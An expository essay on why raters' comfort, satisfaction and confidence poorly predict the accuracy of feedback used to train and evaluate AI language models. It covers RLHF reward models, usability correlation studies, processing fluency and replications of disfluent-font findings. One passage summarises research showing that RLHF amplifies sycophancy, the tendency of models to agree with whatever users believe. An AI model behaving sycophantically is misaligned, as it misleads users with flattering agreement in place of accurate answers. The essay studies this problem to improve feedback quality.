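# Why rater comfort and satisfaction are weak evidence of feedback quality

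## Raters, feedback interfaces and what counts as good feedback

Companies that build AI language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write, either to train a model or to evaluate one. Raters work through a feedback interface, which includes the screen, the question format and any aids they use to view the material and record a judgment. Developers who design or choose an interface often ask raters whether it was easy to use, whether they liked it and whether they were confident in their answers. But developers need the interface to produce correct judgments, and raters can feel comfortable and confident while giving wrong ones.

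### A rating task

A rater has to pick the better of two answers to the question "Why do people call Lucifer the 'morning star'?" The first explains that the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky, and that people may have come to associate it with the Devil. The second says that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. This answer is shorter and sounds more confident, but it wrongly places the sun in the night sky and doesn't answer the question.

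Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used this pair in an experiment with 50 online raters. One rater picked the explanation about Venus. Wu then secretly switched the texts, so the next page showed the planet answer as the rater's own choice and asked for a justification. The rater defended it as "specific and accurate." Raters objected to 9 percent of the 200 switches. Some may have noticed a switch and kept quiet, and the experiment tests what raters say afterwards, not whether their first pick was right. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about self-report, because a rater can fluently explain a judgment they never made.

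### From choices to a trained model

Developers use choices like this one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on selected examples of good answers. Raters then compare outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, developers train the language model further so that its answers score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier behavior.

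The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into the probability of a choice:

P(rater picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of being picked, and a two-point lead gives it about 88 percent. Training finds scores that make the recorded choices likely. The formula has no term for truth, so if raters pick answers like the planet one often enough, those answers get high scores.

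Developers also use raters' judgments to compare finished systems. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes a single overall score from human raters as the de facto standard for assessing open-ended text.

Interfaces differ a good deal in what they show and record. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes six designs. Raters for HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference data from Anthropic, chose between two texts side by side. Raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. DxHF, a newer tool, breaks each answer into separate claims and draws links between corresponding ones. Shi criticizes alignment research for mostly treating these choices as an implementation detail.

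### Random and systematic errors

How raters' mistakes are distributed matters as much as how many they make. Collecting more labels for each pair corrects scattered mistakes but reinforces those that most raters share. If each rater independently has a 70 percent chance of picking the better answer, a majority vote of three is right 78 percent of the time, and a vote of eleven 92 percent. If that chance falls to 40 percent on pairs where the worse answer sounds more authoritative, a vote of eleven is right about 25 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2 percent.

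A reward model averages over many different pairs rather than over repeated votes on one, but the logic carries over. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, errors that are independent and centered on the right answer fade as the dataset grows, while a persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation and can enter the learned reward. (Their own candidate for such a shift, stress among raters, is so far a hypothesis.)

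There is good evidence that raters share at least one error, which is missing factual mistakes in assertive writing. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in model outputs, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and then carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers marked errors in 4.3 percent of ordinary outputs, and the researchers in 20.3 percent. When a hidden instruction made the models write very assertively, the crowdworkers marked fewer errors (2.2 percent) and the researchers more (24.6 percent). When the tone was cautious, the figures were closer, at 7.1 and 12.5 percent. The researchers concede that their own labels, on 300 examples for each error type, are not an unbiased standard, but their bias would have to be large to explain an elevenfold gap that narrows when the tone softens.

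Training can amplify bias in raters' preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show this formally for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. This bias can give agreeing answers a higher learned reward on average than other answers. When it does, optimizing for the reward makes the model agree more often.

Random errors do some damage too. Wu trained reward models on labels flipped at random and found that the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved once 16 percent of labels were wrong for a small model, or 33 percent for a larger one. Which labels are wrong seems to matter more. Flipping the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gap nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30 percent with the largest left it mostly intact. Some systematic errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences*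 (2026) reports that a uniform shift in the graded labels barely changed the resulting model's performance. Errors that correlate with some feature of the answers, such as an assertive tone, are more worrying because a reward model can learn to reward that feature.

### Accuracy and the other things people call quality

"Feedback quality" covers several properties that can change independently. One is accuracy, the share of a rater's judgments that match the reference label. The reference label is the answer the scorer treats as correct, though it can be mistaken.

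Reliability is how far repeated judgments agree, whether between raters or by one rater at different times. Raters can be reliable and still inaccurate. In an earlier round of their study, Hosking and colleagues planted answers that belonged to a different question, and raters scored these lower than the genuine ones over 97 percent of the time, so they were evidently paying attention. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on an index where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call good. Yet a similar setup then produced the large undercount of factual errors.

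Researchers have nevertheless long treated agreement as a proxy for quality. In computational linguistics, they widely took a score of 0.8 as a guarantee that hand-labeled data were fit for use. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed that machine learning can tolerate much lower agreement if the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the model learns the pattern as though it were real, and the performance figures look better than they should. The scheme in *Consistency is Key* (2023) also checks whether each rater agrees with their own earlier labels, and classes data as straightforward or of good quality when both kinds of agreement are high. Raters who all share a stable bias toward assertive prose would therefore pass both checks.

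Validity is how well a measure captures what its users want to measure. An overall preference score is a reasonably valid measure of which answers people like, but a less valid measure of which answers are correct. When Hosking and colleagues related overall scores to ten types of error, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

Speed is the number of judgments a rater completes in a given time, which is separate from how much information each judgment provides. Choosing between two answers yields one comparison, while ranking nine yields 36. Those 36 overlap so heavily that the InstructGPT team trained on all the comparisons from one prompt together to limit overfitting. A developer who switches from pairs to rankings may well get more comparisons per hour, but whether more of them are right depends on how well raters can keep nine texts in mind.

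In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and identified seven qualities of good feedback. They usefully distinguish low variance, low systematic error and information content. But their list also includes ease (little effort and time), and they treat users' satisfaction as one way to evaluate how expressive the feedback is. Ease is worth wanting, but listing it as a "quality" alongside freedom from bias can lead a developer to mistake a gain in comfort for a gain in label quality. Developers may also be tempted to rely on ease because it is simpler to measure. A survey about effort needs only the raters, whereas bias, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues note, is hard to estimate without a reference set of known answers.

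### What raters report

Subjective measures are what raters report about a tool or their work with it. There are five main ones, and each requires a different question.

| Measure | What the rater reports | Usual way to collect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease or workload | How much effort the task took | A questionnaire such as NASA-TLX after a task; response time is a rough proxy |
| Confidence | How likely a judgment is to be correct | A percentage or slider beside each judgment |
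| Trust | How far the rater would depend on the tool or its advice | Agreement with statements such as "I can rely on this tool" |
| Satisfaction | Whether the tool met the rater's needs and expectations | A questionnaire after a session, such as the System Usability Scale |
| Preference | Which of two tools the rater would rather use | A direct choice after trying both, or a log of which one raters pick |

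Raters can report their confidence in each judgment, while reports of the other four usually concern a whole session or tool. Researchers can therefore compare confidence with correctness item by item, measuring both how well it matches accuracy overall (calibration) and how well it separates right judgments from wrong ones (resolution).

John Brooke created the System Usability Scale (SUS) in the mid-1980s. In *SUS*, his retrospective on the scale, he recalls that he needed something quick to give customers at the end of a half-hour laboratory session at Digital Equipment Co. Users mark ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A favorable one, as HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) gives it, is "I thought the system was easy to use." Favorable statements alternate with complaints, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex." A favorable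 statement contributes its mark minus 1, a complaint contributes 5 minus its mark, and the scorer multiplies the sum by 2.5. Someone who marks 4 for every favorable statement and 2 for every complaint therefore scores 75. Scores run from 0 to 100, a range Brooke chose because managers would grasp it faster, but they are not percentages. The average across systems is about 68. Brooke also cites research that finds the scale reliable and valid. That seems right for its purpose of measuring how usable people perceive a system to be, but none of the ten statements covers whether the user got the right answer.

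For workload, the common instrument is the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed over more than 40 laboratory, simulation and in-flight experiments. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. The short wording of the first, which *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) reproduces, is "How mentally demanding was the task?" The person marks a point on a line, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The person then goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. If w is the number of times a scale wins and r is its rating, then

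overall workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

On the performance scale, people rate how successful they *think* they were, so a rater who missed the error in the planet answer could report complete success. According to NASA's instructions, some people also feel the workload must have been low if they did well, so their workload ratings may partly reflect how well they think they did. (*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, by Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, reviews researchers' wider doubts about how mental workload is defined and measured.) Even an honest low workload score is ambiguous for rating work, because the interface may have spared the rater some needless searching, or the rater may not have looked anything up.

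### Where accuracy belongs in usability

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), international standard 9241-11, divides usability into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals." Efficiency is the resources, including time and human effort, that users spend relative to the results. Satisfaction is how far users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

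Rater accuracy falls under effectiveness, speed and workload under efficiency, and liking a tool under satisfaction. But accuracy counts as effectiveness only if the goal is a correct judgment, and the ISO standard lets the evaluator specify the goal. If a developer sets the goal as "submit a label for every item," an interface can be fully effective even when most of the labels are wrong. Raters may have a different goal, such as finishing the batch, and may be satisfied with an interface because it helps them do that. ISO also notes that users may not know an error has occurred, in which case the error is unlikely to lower their satisfaction.

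How much weight satisfaction deserves depends on the kind of system. Brooke had earlier worked on displays for industrial plant operators and decision aids for doctors, where the main question was whether people reached the right conclusion with few mistakes and little effort, and their opinions of the system mattered little. Opinions became important to him with office software, because a product with a bad reputation cost more to support and was harder to sell. Raters use a feedback interface at work for long periods, so their opinions matter somewhat, but the interface's purpose is much closer to that of a decision aid for doctors.

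### How much a preference should count

Suppose a developer has two interfaces, A and B, and most raters prefer B. How much should the developer's belief that B yields more accurate judgments rise? Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer. The developer should multiply the prior odds that B is more accurate by this ratio:

P(raters prefer B, if B is more accurate) / P(raters prefer B, if B is not more accurate)

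Suppose a developer starts with even odds on which of two interfaces is more accurate. If raters prefer the more accurate interface in 60 of every 100 comparisons, the likelihood ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the developer's belief that the preferred interface is more accurate should rise from 50 to 60 percent. If they prefer it in 90 of every 100, the belief should rise to 90 percent. If preference is unrelated to accuracy, the ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 50 percent. The ratio can fall below 1 when a feature raters like also hides errors from them, as when a tidy summary leaves out the sentence with the mistake.

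Asking more raters doesn't solve this problem. A thousand responses can establish beyond doubt that raters prefer B, but estimating the ratio requires studies that measured both what people preferred and how well they did.

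## How closely satisfaction follows performance in usability studies

Usability researchers have compared what users like with how well they perform since at least the early 1990s. They usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that satisfaction and performance rise together in a perfect straight line. Most published averages are positive, so satisfied users tend to perform somewhat better. But the estimates range from under .2 to over .5, and the low ones come from conditions more like rating work.

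### Four studies

Nielsen and Levy (1994) gathered 57 papers that reported both users' performance and their opinions. Across 113 pairs of designs, performance and preference correlated at .44. In about three-quarters of cases, users preferred the design they performed better with. Nielsen and Levy concluded that choosing between interfaces on users' opinions alone has a fairly good chance of success. But they also warned that in many cases, people like a system better even though it is "measurably worse for them," a warning Pittas (2002) quoted on a mailing list in *Usability Must Die*.

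Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) had 87 people carry out 20 search tasks about programming problems, and found that the time people took was almost unrelated to the quality of their solutions. They advised researchers to measure effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately. Their clearest result is about time, so it is only indirect evidence of whether liking an interface predicts accuracy.

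In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), Hornbæk and Law tried to resolve the disagreement with original data instead of published summaries. They requested the data behind 386 papers and obtained 73 usable data sets, 39 of which included measures of both effectiveness (error rates, for example) and satisfaction. The average correlation between the two was .164, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about .10 to .23, and the correlation was positive in 86 percent of the studies. In the studies that recorded both errors and preference, the error rate was about 13 percent on the interfaces users preferred and 18 percent on the others. Four out of five authors supplied no usable data, and it's hard to know whether their studies would have raised or lowered the average.

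Two years later Sauro and Lewis, in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, collected 97 data sets from 90 usability tests, mostly run by companies on products such as printers, websites and accounting software. Their main result, correlations of .44 to .60, covers every pair of measures taken on single tasks, including pairs such as errors and time that don't involve opinions. The correlations between satisfaction and performance were .44 to .51 (ignoring signs) when users gave their opinion right after each task, but only .16 to .25 when they filled in a questionnaire at the end of the session.

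Sauro and Lewis argue that all these measures reflect a single underlying quality, usability, and that product teams can reasonably combine them into one score. They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that vary together. Completion, time and errors formed one group, and the two satisfaction measures formed another. *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) also interprets the result as one construct with an objective and a subjective factor. A single score may be good enough for a company that wants to rank its products, but for a developer who needs accurate labels, the split between the two groups matters more than what they share.

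### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from when researchers asked about satisfaction. In most of Hornbæk and Law's studies, participants filled in a satisfaction questionnaire only once or twice. When Sauro and Lewis looked at end-of-session questionnaires alone, the correlation between satisfaction and errors was .16 (again ignoring the sign), close to the .196 that Hornbæk and Law found. Sauro and Lewis suggest that by the end of a session people are also reacting to the brand, their past use of the product and whichever task came last. On the SUS, for example, people rate whether they would like to use the system frequently, which invites that sort of reaction.

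The tasks differed too. Sauro and Lewis's users mostly did office jobs with a clear end, such as submitting an expense report or putting paper in a printer, while Hornbæk and Law's studies ranged from clicking on targets to writing privacy rules. Hornbæk and Law did not find that difficult tasks weakened the link between satisfaction and performance, but the way researchers defined success did matter. Mistakes along the way, such as a missed click, had a correlation of .441 with efficiency, while errors in the final result had one of .155. A missed click delays the user immediately, but someone can produce a wrong result quickly. Both figures concern speed, not satisfaction, though a mistake that delays users probably also annoys them more.

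Averaging can make a correlation look much larger. Sauro and Lewis found a correlation between satisfaction and task completion of .42 when they treated every attempt as a separate data point, and .68 when they first averaged the results for each task, which smooths out differences between people. In *Predicting Task Completion with the System Usability Scale*, Sauro reports that questionnaire scores and task performance usually had a correlation of .2 to .3 within a single test. When he grouped 833 users by the share of tasks they had completed and averaged the SUS scores in each group, the correlation was .9. The average score was 40 among users who completed no tasks and 70 among those who completed all of them. But averaging within these groups removes all the variation in scores among people who did equally well, and that variation is why one person's score predicts so little. The .9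 is also a correlation across groups of users, not across products.

Unreliable measures pull correlations toward zero. The standard correction is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of satisfaction × reliability of performance)

Hornbæk and Law found that questionnaires researchers wrote themselves had an average reliability of .74, where 1 means the questions measure the same thing perfectly consistently. If that were the only source of noise, the true correlation behind the observed .164 would be about .19. If the performance measure also had a reliability of just .5, because each person did only a few tasks, the true correlation would be about .27. Noise therefore explains some of the weakness of the correlation, but probably not most of it.

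### From a correlation to a choice

A developer who has to pick an interface needs to know how often the better-liked one will also be the better one. Suppose someone draws two cases at random and bets that the one with the higher satisfaction also has the better performance. If the two measures follow a bivariate normal distribution (each is bell-shaped, and the relationship between them is linear), the chance of winning the bet is

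P(higher-rated case performs better) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula follows from the difference in satisfaction between the two cases and the difference in performance. Both differences average zero, and the correlation between them is also r. They can be written in terms of two independent standard normal variables, and a point plotted from those variables is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The directions in which both differences are positive span an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), as do those in which both are negative. Adding the two angles and dividing by a full circle, 2π, gives the probability that the differences have the same sign, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

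The last column of this table gives the ratio that Bayes' rule requires, the chance of winning the bet divided by the chance of losing it.

| Measures | r | Chance that the higher-rated case performs better | Ratio for Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction (Hornbæk and Law) | .164 | 55.2% | 1.2 |
| Completion and end-of-session satisfaction (Sauro and Lewis) | .24 | 57.7% | 1.4 |
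| Performance and preference (Nielsen and Levy) | .44 | 64.5% | 1.8 |
| Completion and satisfaction after each task (Sauro and Lewis) | .51 | 67.0% | 2.0 |

A coin flip would be right half the time. Compared with that, choosing by satisfaction adds about five correct choices in every 100 when the correlation is .164, and 14 or 15 when it is .44.

A large gap in satisfaction is better evidence of a difference in performance than a small one. The probability that the better-liked case also performs better is Φ(r × g / √(1 − r²)), where r is the correlation between satisfaction and performance, g is the satisfaction gap in standard deviations of the gaps between random pairs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap of two standard deviations, this probability is 84 percent if r is .44, but only 63 percent if r is .164. Only about one pair in 20 has a larger gap.

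These figures rest on assumptions that real data only partly meet. Task completion is pass or fail, not bell-shaped, and ratings often bunch near the top of the scale. The two cases also have to be a random pair from the population in which researchers measured r. In Nielsen and Levy's own data, users preferred the better-performing design in about 75 percent of cases, while the formula predicts 64.5 percent. One possible reason is that many of the papers compared a new design with an older one that it improved on in every way. A count of agreements includes this shared advantage, which a correlation ignores. A developer choosing between two promising candidates should probably expect agreement closer to 64.5 percent.

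### Differences between users and differences between designs

Using these correlations to choose between interfaces raises a more serious problem. In all but four of Sauro and Lewis's studies, a single group of users worked with a single product, so the correlations mostly describe which users of a product, or which tasks, go with higher satisfaction. They don't show whether people perform better with the products they like more, and the relationship between products can even have the opposite sign from the relationship within one product.

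Three hypothetical rating interfaces differ in how much evidence they show. Interface A gives raters the full source documents, B gives short excerpts, and C shows only the answers. Three raters use each one. The table gives their satisfaction out of 100, followed by their accuracy.

| Interface | Least satisfied rater | Middle rater | Most satisfied rater | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
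| A (full sources) | 50, 80% | 60, 84% | 70, 88% | 60, 84% |
| B (excerpts) | 60, 72% | 70, 76% | 80, 80% | 70, 76% |
| C (answers only) | 70, 64% | 80, 68% | 90, 72% | 80, 68% |

Among the users of any one interface, the correlation between satisfaction and accuracy is +1, because skilled readers find the work easier and get more of it right. Across the three interfaces' averages, the correlation is −1, because each step from A to C gives raters less to read and makes errors harder to find. A developer who surveyed only the users of A would see that more satisfied raters are more accurate, but choosing the interface with the highest satisfaction would then lower accuracy by 16 percentage points. Pooling all nine raters gives a correlation of about −.32, which matches neither pattern.

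The developer is choosing an interface, not a rater, so the relevant correlation is the one across designs. The developer would have to establish that correlation before using satisfaction in place of accuracy.

With ordinary software, people tend to be more satisfied with the designs they perform better on. Nielsen and Levy's correlation of .44 is relevant here because they compared pairs of designs, and Nielsen later reported .53 for websites. Research Collective's *performance vs preference* describes a 2012 comparison of 298 designs in which the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, also found a positive correlation, with a meaningful number of exceptions. In 2014, Kortum and Peres reported a field study of various products and a laboratory study in which they controlled how far users could succeed. In both studies, SUS scores had reasonably strong positive correlations with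 success rates, across individuals and across whole systems. The laboratory result is especially useful because it is harder to explain by capable people simply giving higher scores. A reversal like the one in the example is therefore possible, but it isn't what researchers normally find with everyday products.

Users seem to be better at spotting a bad design than at ranking two acceptable ones. Kissel (1995), in *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, had 12 people look up customers' account numbers with a typed command, a two-level menu and a scrolling list. Everyone rated the command line lowest, and performance was also worst with it. But five of the 12 rated the list best, although people were faster with the menu. Ratings matched performance more closely among people who knew many types of software, so Kissel suggested using experienced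 evaluators when only opinions are available. With 12 participants, that pattern could easily be due to chance.

Even when users are more satisfied with the better design, the difference in satisfaction can be a poor measure of the difference in performance. Sauro describes two expense-report web applications on which the same 26 people did the same tasks. The SUS scores were 53 and 82, a very large difference, but users completed 89 percent of the tasks on one and 97 percent on the other.

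### Failures that users cannot see

A shopper who can't complete a purchase knows it because no order confirmation appears, but a rater who overlooks a factual error sees the next item appear just as it would after a correct judgment. Raters can usually fix the mistakes they notice before submitting a label, so the wrong labels that remain are mostly ones the rater believed in or was unsure about.

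Even in ordinary usability tests, users sometimes give high ratings to tasks they failed. In a separate analysis, Sauro looked at 19,576 task attempts, about 29 percent of which failed. Users gave the highest possible rating to 14 percent of the failed attempts, and at least 70 percent of the maximum to about a third of them. Sauro thinks a major reason is that users don't always know they have failed, which is plausible, although his data don't record who noticed.

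The same data suggest that developers can learn more from complaints than from praise. Users completed about 71 percent of tasks overall. The completion rate was only modestly higher, at 83 percent, among attempts with the highest rating, but it was 22 percent among those with the lowest.

Asking people directly about their performance doesn't clearly solve the problem. In six of Hornbæk and Law's studies, researchers asked participants how well they had done, such as how accurate their answers were. These self-assessments had an average correlation of .22 with measured effectiveness, which was not significantly different from zero. The correlations in individual studies ranged from −.23 to .80, so some people in some settings evidently can judge their own work.

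A simple model shows how much visibility could matter. Suppose that users fail 30 percent of tasks and notice a share v of those failures, and that they never think they've failed when they haven't. Suppose too that success affects satisfaction only when users perceive it, and that perceived success and satisfaction have a correlation of .55. The correlation between satisfaction and actual success is then

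r = .55 × √(0.7v / (1 − 0.3v))

The correlation r is about .51 if users notice 90 percent of their failures and about .15 if they notice 10 percent. These values are close to the highest and lowest in the table of correlations above, though the real studies also differed in other ways. For rating, the lower value seems more realistic, at least for factual accuracy, because the crowdworkers that Hosking and colleagues tested marked errors in only about a fifth as many outputs as the researchers did.

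Recent work with AI systems is consistent with these findings. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) studied people using language models for travel plans, data analysis and summaries of related research. Across 184 sessions, users' satisfaction had a correlation of .03 with the quality of the finished work. A language model scored that quality against a rubric, and its scores had a correlation of .68 with the researchers' own on a sample of sessions. The researchers had kept only sessions that ended with a finished product, which removes the most obvious failures and makes the data more like rating, where nearly every item ends with a label.

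With 184 sessions, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as .17, so the result is compatible with Hornbæk and Law's average but much harder to reconcile with Nielsen and Levy's. Noise in the model's scoring would weaken any correlation, but an underlying correlation of .44 should still appear as roughly .3.

Among sessions of similar quality, users were less satisfied when they had to write and read more text (r = −.24). Imai and colleagues also measured confidence in a further 42 sessions, in which people used a language model to analyze a data set and make a chart. Confidence had a correlation of about zero with quality, though a sample that small can't rule out a moderate link. Longer sessions tended to produce worse charts, but people were more confident after them. Among sessions of similar quality, the correlation between confidence and the amount of text was .41.

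## Why a judgment that comes easily feels correct

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, understand or recall something. People often treat that ease as a sign that a statement is true, or that they have understood it. Type size, layout, the amount of text and the style of the answers all affect how easy the work feels, which helps explain how an interface can make raters more confident without making them more accurate.

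### From easy reading to confidence

Features such as clear type, a familiar phrase or a tidy list can make material easy to process. The reader feels this ease, often without noticing where it comes from, and attributes it to the content or to their own grasp of it. The reader then becomes more confident without having learned anything new about whether the content is right.

People can attribute ease to the wrong cause in several ways. *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information* (Rhodes and Castel, 2008) describes two earlier examples. Werth and Strack (2003) showed people questions with their answers, and they were more inclined to think they would have known an answer when the text had high contrast. Oppenheimer (2006) found that readers rated an author as more intelligent when the font was easy to read.

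A statement can also seem truer because it is easy to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated at 0.49 by combining 70 studies. Clear type is therefore unlikely to make a rater accept an obvious falsehood, but it might tip a choice between two answers that seem about equally good.

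Rhodes and Castel tested whether ease also distorts people's judgments of their own memory. They had 20 students study 36 words, half in 18-point type and half in 48-point type, and rate their confidence in recalling each one from 0 to 100. The average rating was 48.6 for the small words and 60.8 for the large ones, but the students recalled both equally well.

In a second experiment, 28 students went through the whole procedure twice with different words. They became less overconfident with practice, as their average rating fell from 47 on the first list to 32 on the second, much closer to the 20 percent or so that they recalled. But they still gave higher ratings to the words in large type. Raters could likewise come to match their average confidence to their accuracy while a misleading feature still affects which items they feel sure about.

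Rhodes and Castel also found that the effect persisted after they warned people that type size hardly matters. It disappeared when they made the large words harder to read, which suggests that ease of reading caused the effect rather than size itself. However, later work suggests that type size stops affecting people's predictions when they read longer sentences. Raters of AI outputs mostly read whole paragraphs, so type size probably affects their judgments less than these experiments suggest.

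### When ease is a good clue

Relying on ease can be reasonable. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people do it because they have learned that fluency and truth tend to go together. This is plausible because different sources often repeat the same true statements but make different mistakes. Someone who knows a subject well will also find many correct statements about it familiar.

If people learn to link ease with truth, training should be able to change that link. In one of the three experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, a learning phase altered the usual relationship between fluency and truth, which reversed the effect. In another, participants learned a negative relationship between color contrast and truth, then applied it to statements that were easy to process because the participants had seen them before. So people can learn to distrust ease, although practice alone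 did not teach Rhodes and Castel's students to do so. One possible reason for the difference is that a reversed relationship is easier to notice than no relationship.

Ease, like raters' preferences, is evidence of a right answer only to the extent that it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. If an editor rewrites everything in the same clear style, true and false statements will feel equally easy, and ease will no longer be evidence of truth. But the reader may keep relying on ease, because nothing on the page shows that it has stopped indicating truth.

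Raters are in much the same position as that reader. A language model can write a wrong answer with the same grammar, structure and polish as a right one. The interface can also bias raters if it displays the two answers differently, for example by formatting the headings and lists in one but showing raw symbols in the other. Displaying both the same way prevents this bias, but it doesn't stop a rater from becoming too confident about the pair as a whole.

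### Why the popular answer feels right

The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people are more confident when they choose the answer that most people give, whether or not it is correct. In experiments he published in 2008, people chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence. On questions that most people got right, those who chose the correct answer were more confident than those who chose the wrong one, but on questions that most people got wrong, those who chose the wrong answer were more confident. People also tended to reach the popular answer faster.

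In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat proposes that a person who considers a question brings to mind a small sample of facts, associations and hunches. The person picks the answer that most of the sample favors, and feels confident to the extent that the sample agrees. People with similar experience draw on similar material, so the answer most people reach is also the one for which each person tends to find the most consistent support.

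Suppose each person thinks of five clues, each with an independent 70 percent chance of favoring answer X, and chooses the answer that most of the clues favor. About 84 percent of people will choose X. On average, 77 percent of their clues will agree with their choice, compared with 64 percent for people who choose the other answer. If confidence reflects that agreement, people who choose X will be more confident, whether or not X is correct.

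On most ordinary questions the majority is right, so confidence is usually a helpful sign of accuracy, but it misleads when people share a misconception. In another paper from 2012, *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat paired people up after they had answered separately and took the answer of each pair's more confident member. This improved accuracy on questions that most people got right and lowered it on those that most people got wrong.

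The same would apply to a developer who gives extra weight to confident raters or discards labels that raters were unsure about. This should help when most raters can spot the better answer, but if they share a weakness, such as missing factual errors in assertive writing, it would tend to remove the correct minority. Koriat studied short questions with two possible answers, so the pattern may not hold for long AI outputs, although picking the better of two texts is also a choice between two options.

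### Feeling of learning and actual learning

Following a clear explanation can make people feel they have mastered the material when they haven't. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses either to classes in which they took an active part or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups received the same content and handouts. The students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less.

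In *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, a plainer account of the work, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that cognitive struggle is a sign of deep learning. A student at a smooth lecture may follow every step without finding out whether they could have worked it out themselves. A rater who follows a well-organized AI explanation without testing any part of it is in a similar position.

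Later studies have had mixed results on whether students feel they learn less in active classes. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in lecture-based classes. This is an association from a survey, so other differences between the classes may have contributed. In a randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions and liked them better. The researchers suggest that students at this stage may be better at judging their own learning, or that the content made the difference. Effort doesn't always feel unproductive, so a developer can't assume that an interface raters dislike is making them think.

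### Hard-to-read type

If ease makes people overconfident, making an interface harder to use might improve their judgment. A 2007 experiment seemed to support this idea. Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three math problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Students who read the problems in a clear font solved 1.90 on average, and those given a hard-to-read font solved 2.45. The researchers proposed that students given the hard-to-read font mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

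The result appeared in popular books and more than 130 academic articles, but the combined evidence does not support it. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. The 7,367 participants averaged 1.43 correct answers with the clear font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more, which rules out anything close to the original gain of 0.55. One online experiment supplied about 70 percent of the participants, but the researchers also found no effect when they gave every experiment equal weight.

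The original result seems to have been an accident of sampling. The whole difference came from one problem, about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved with the hard-to-read font and 4 of 20 solved with the clear one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the students with the clear font had solved it too, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

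Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley later suggested that a hard-to-read font helps only people who are able enough to benefit from thinking longer. Meyer and colleagues tested this in several ways and found no support for it. In four experiments, Yale students averaged 2.16 with the clear font and 2.09 with the hard one. Meyer and colleagues also looked at 2,145 people who could solve all three problems after a hint that the tempting answers were wrong. Before the hint, they had averaged 2.46 with the clear font and 2.45 with the hard one, so the hard font didn't help even people who clearly had the ability. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021, *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*) reached the same conclusion for a wider range of problems, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

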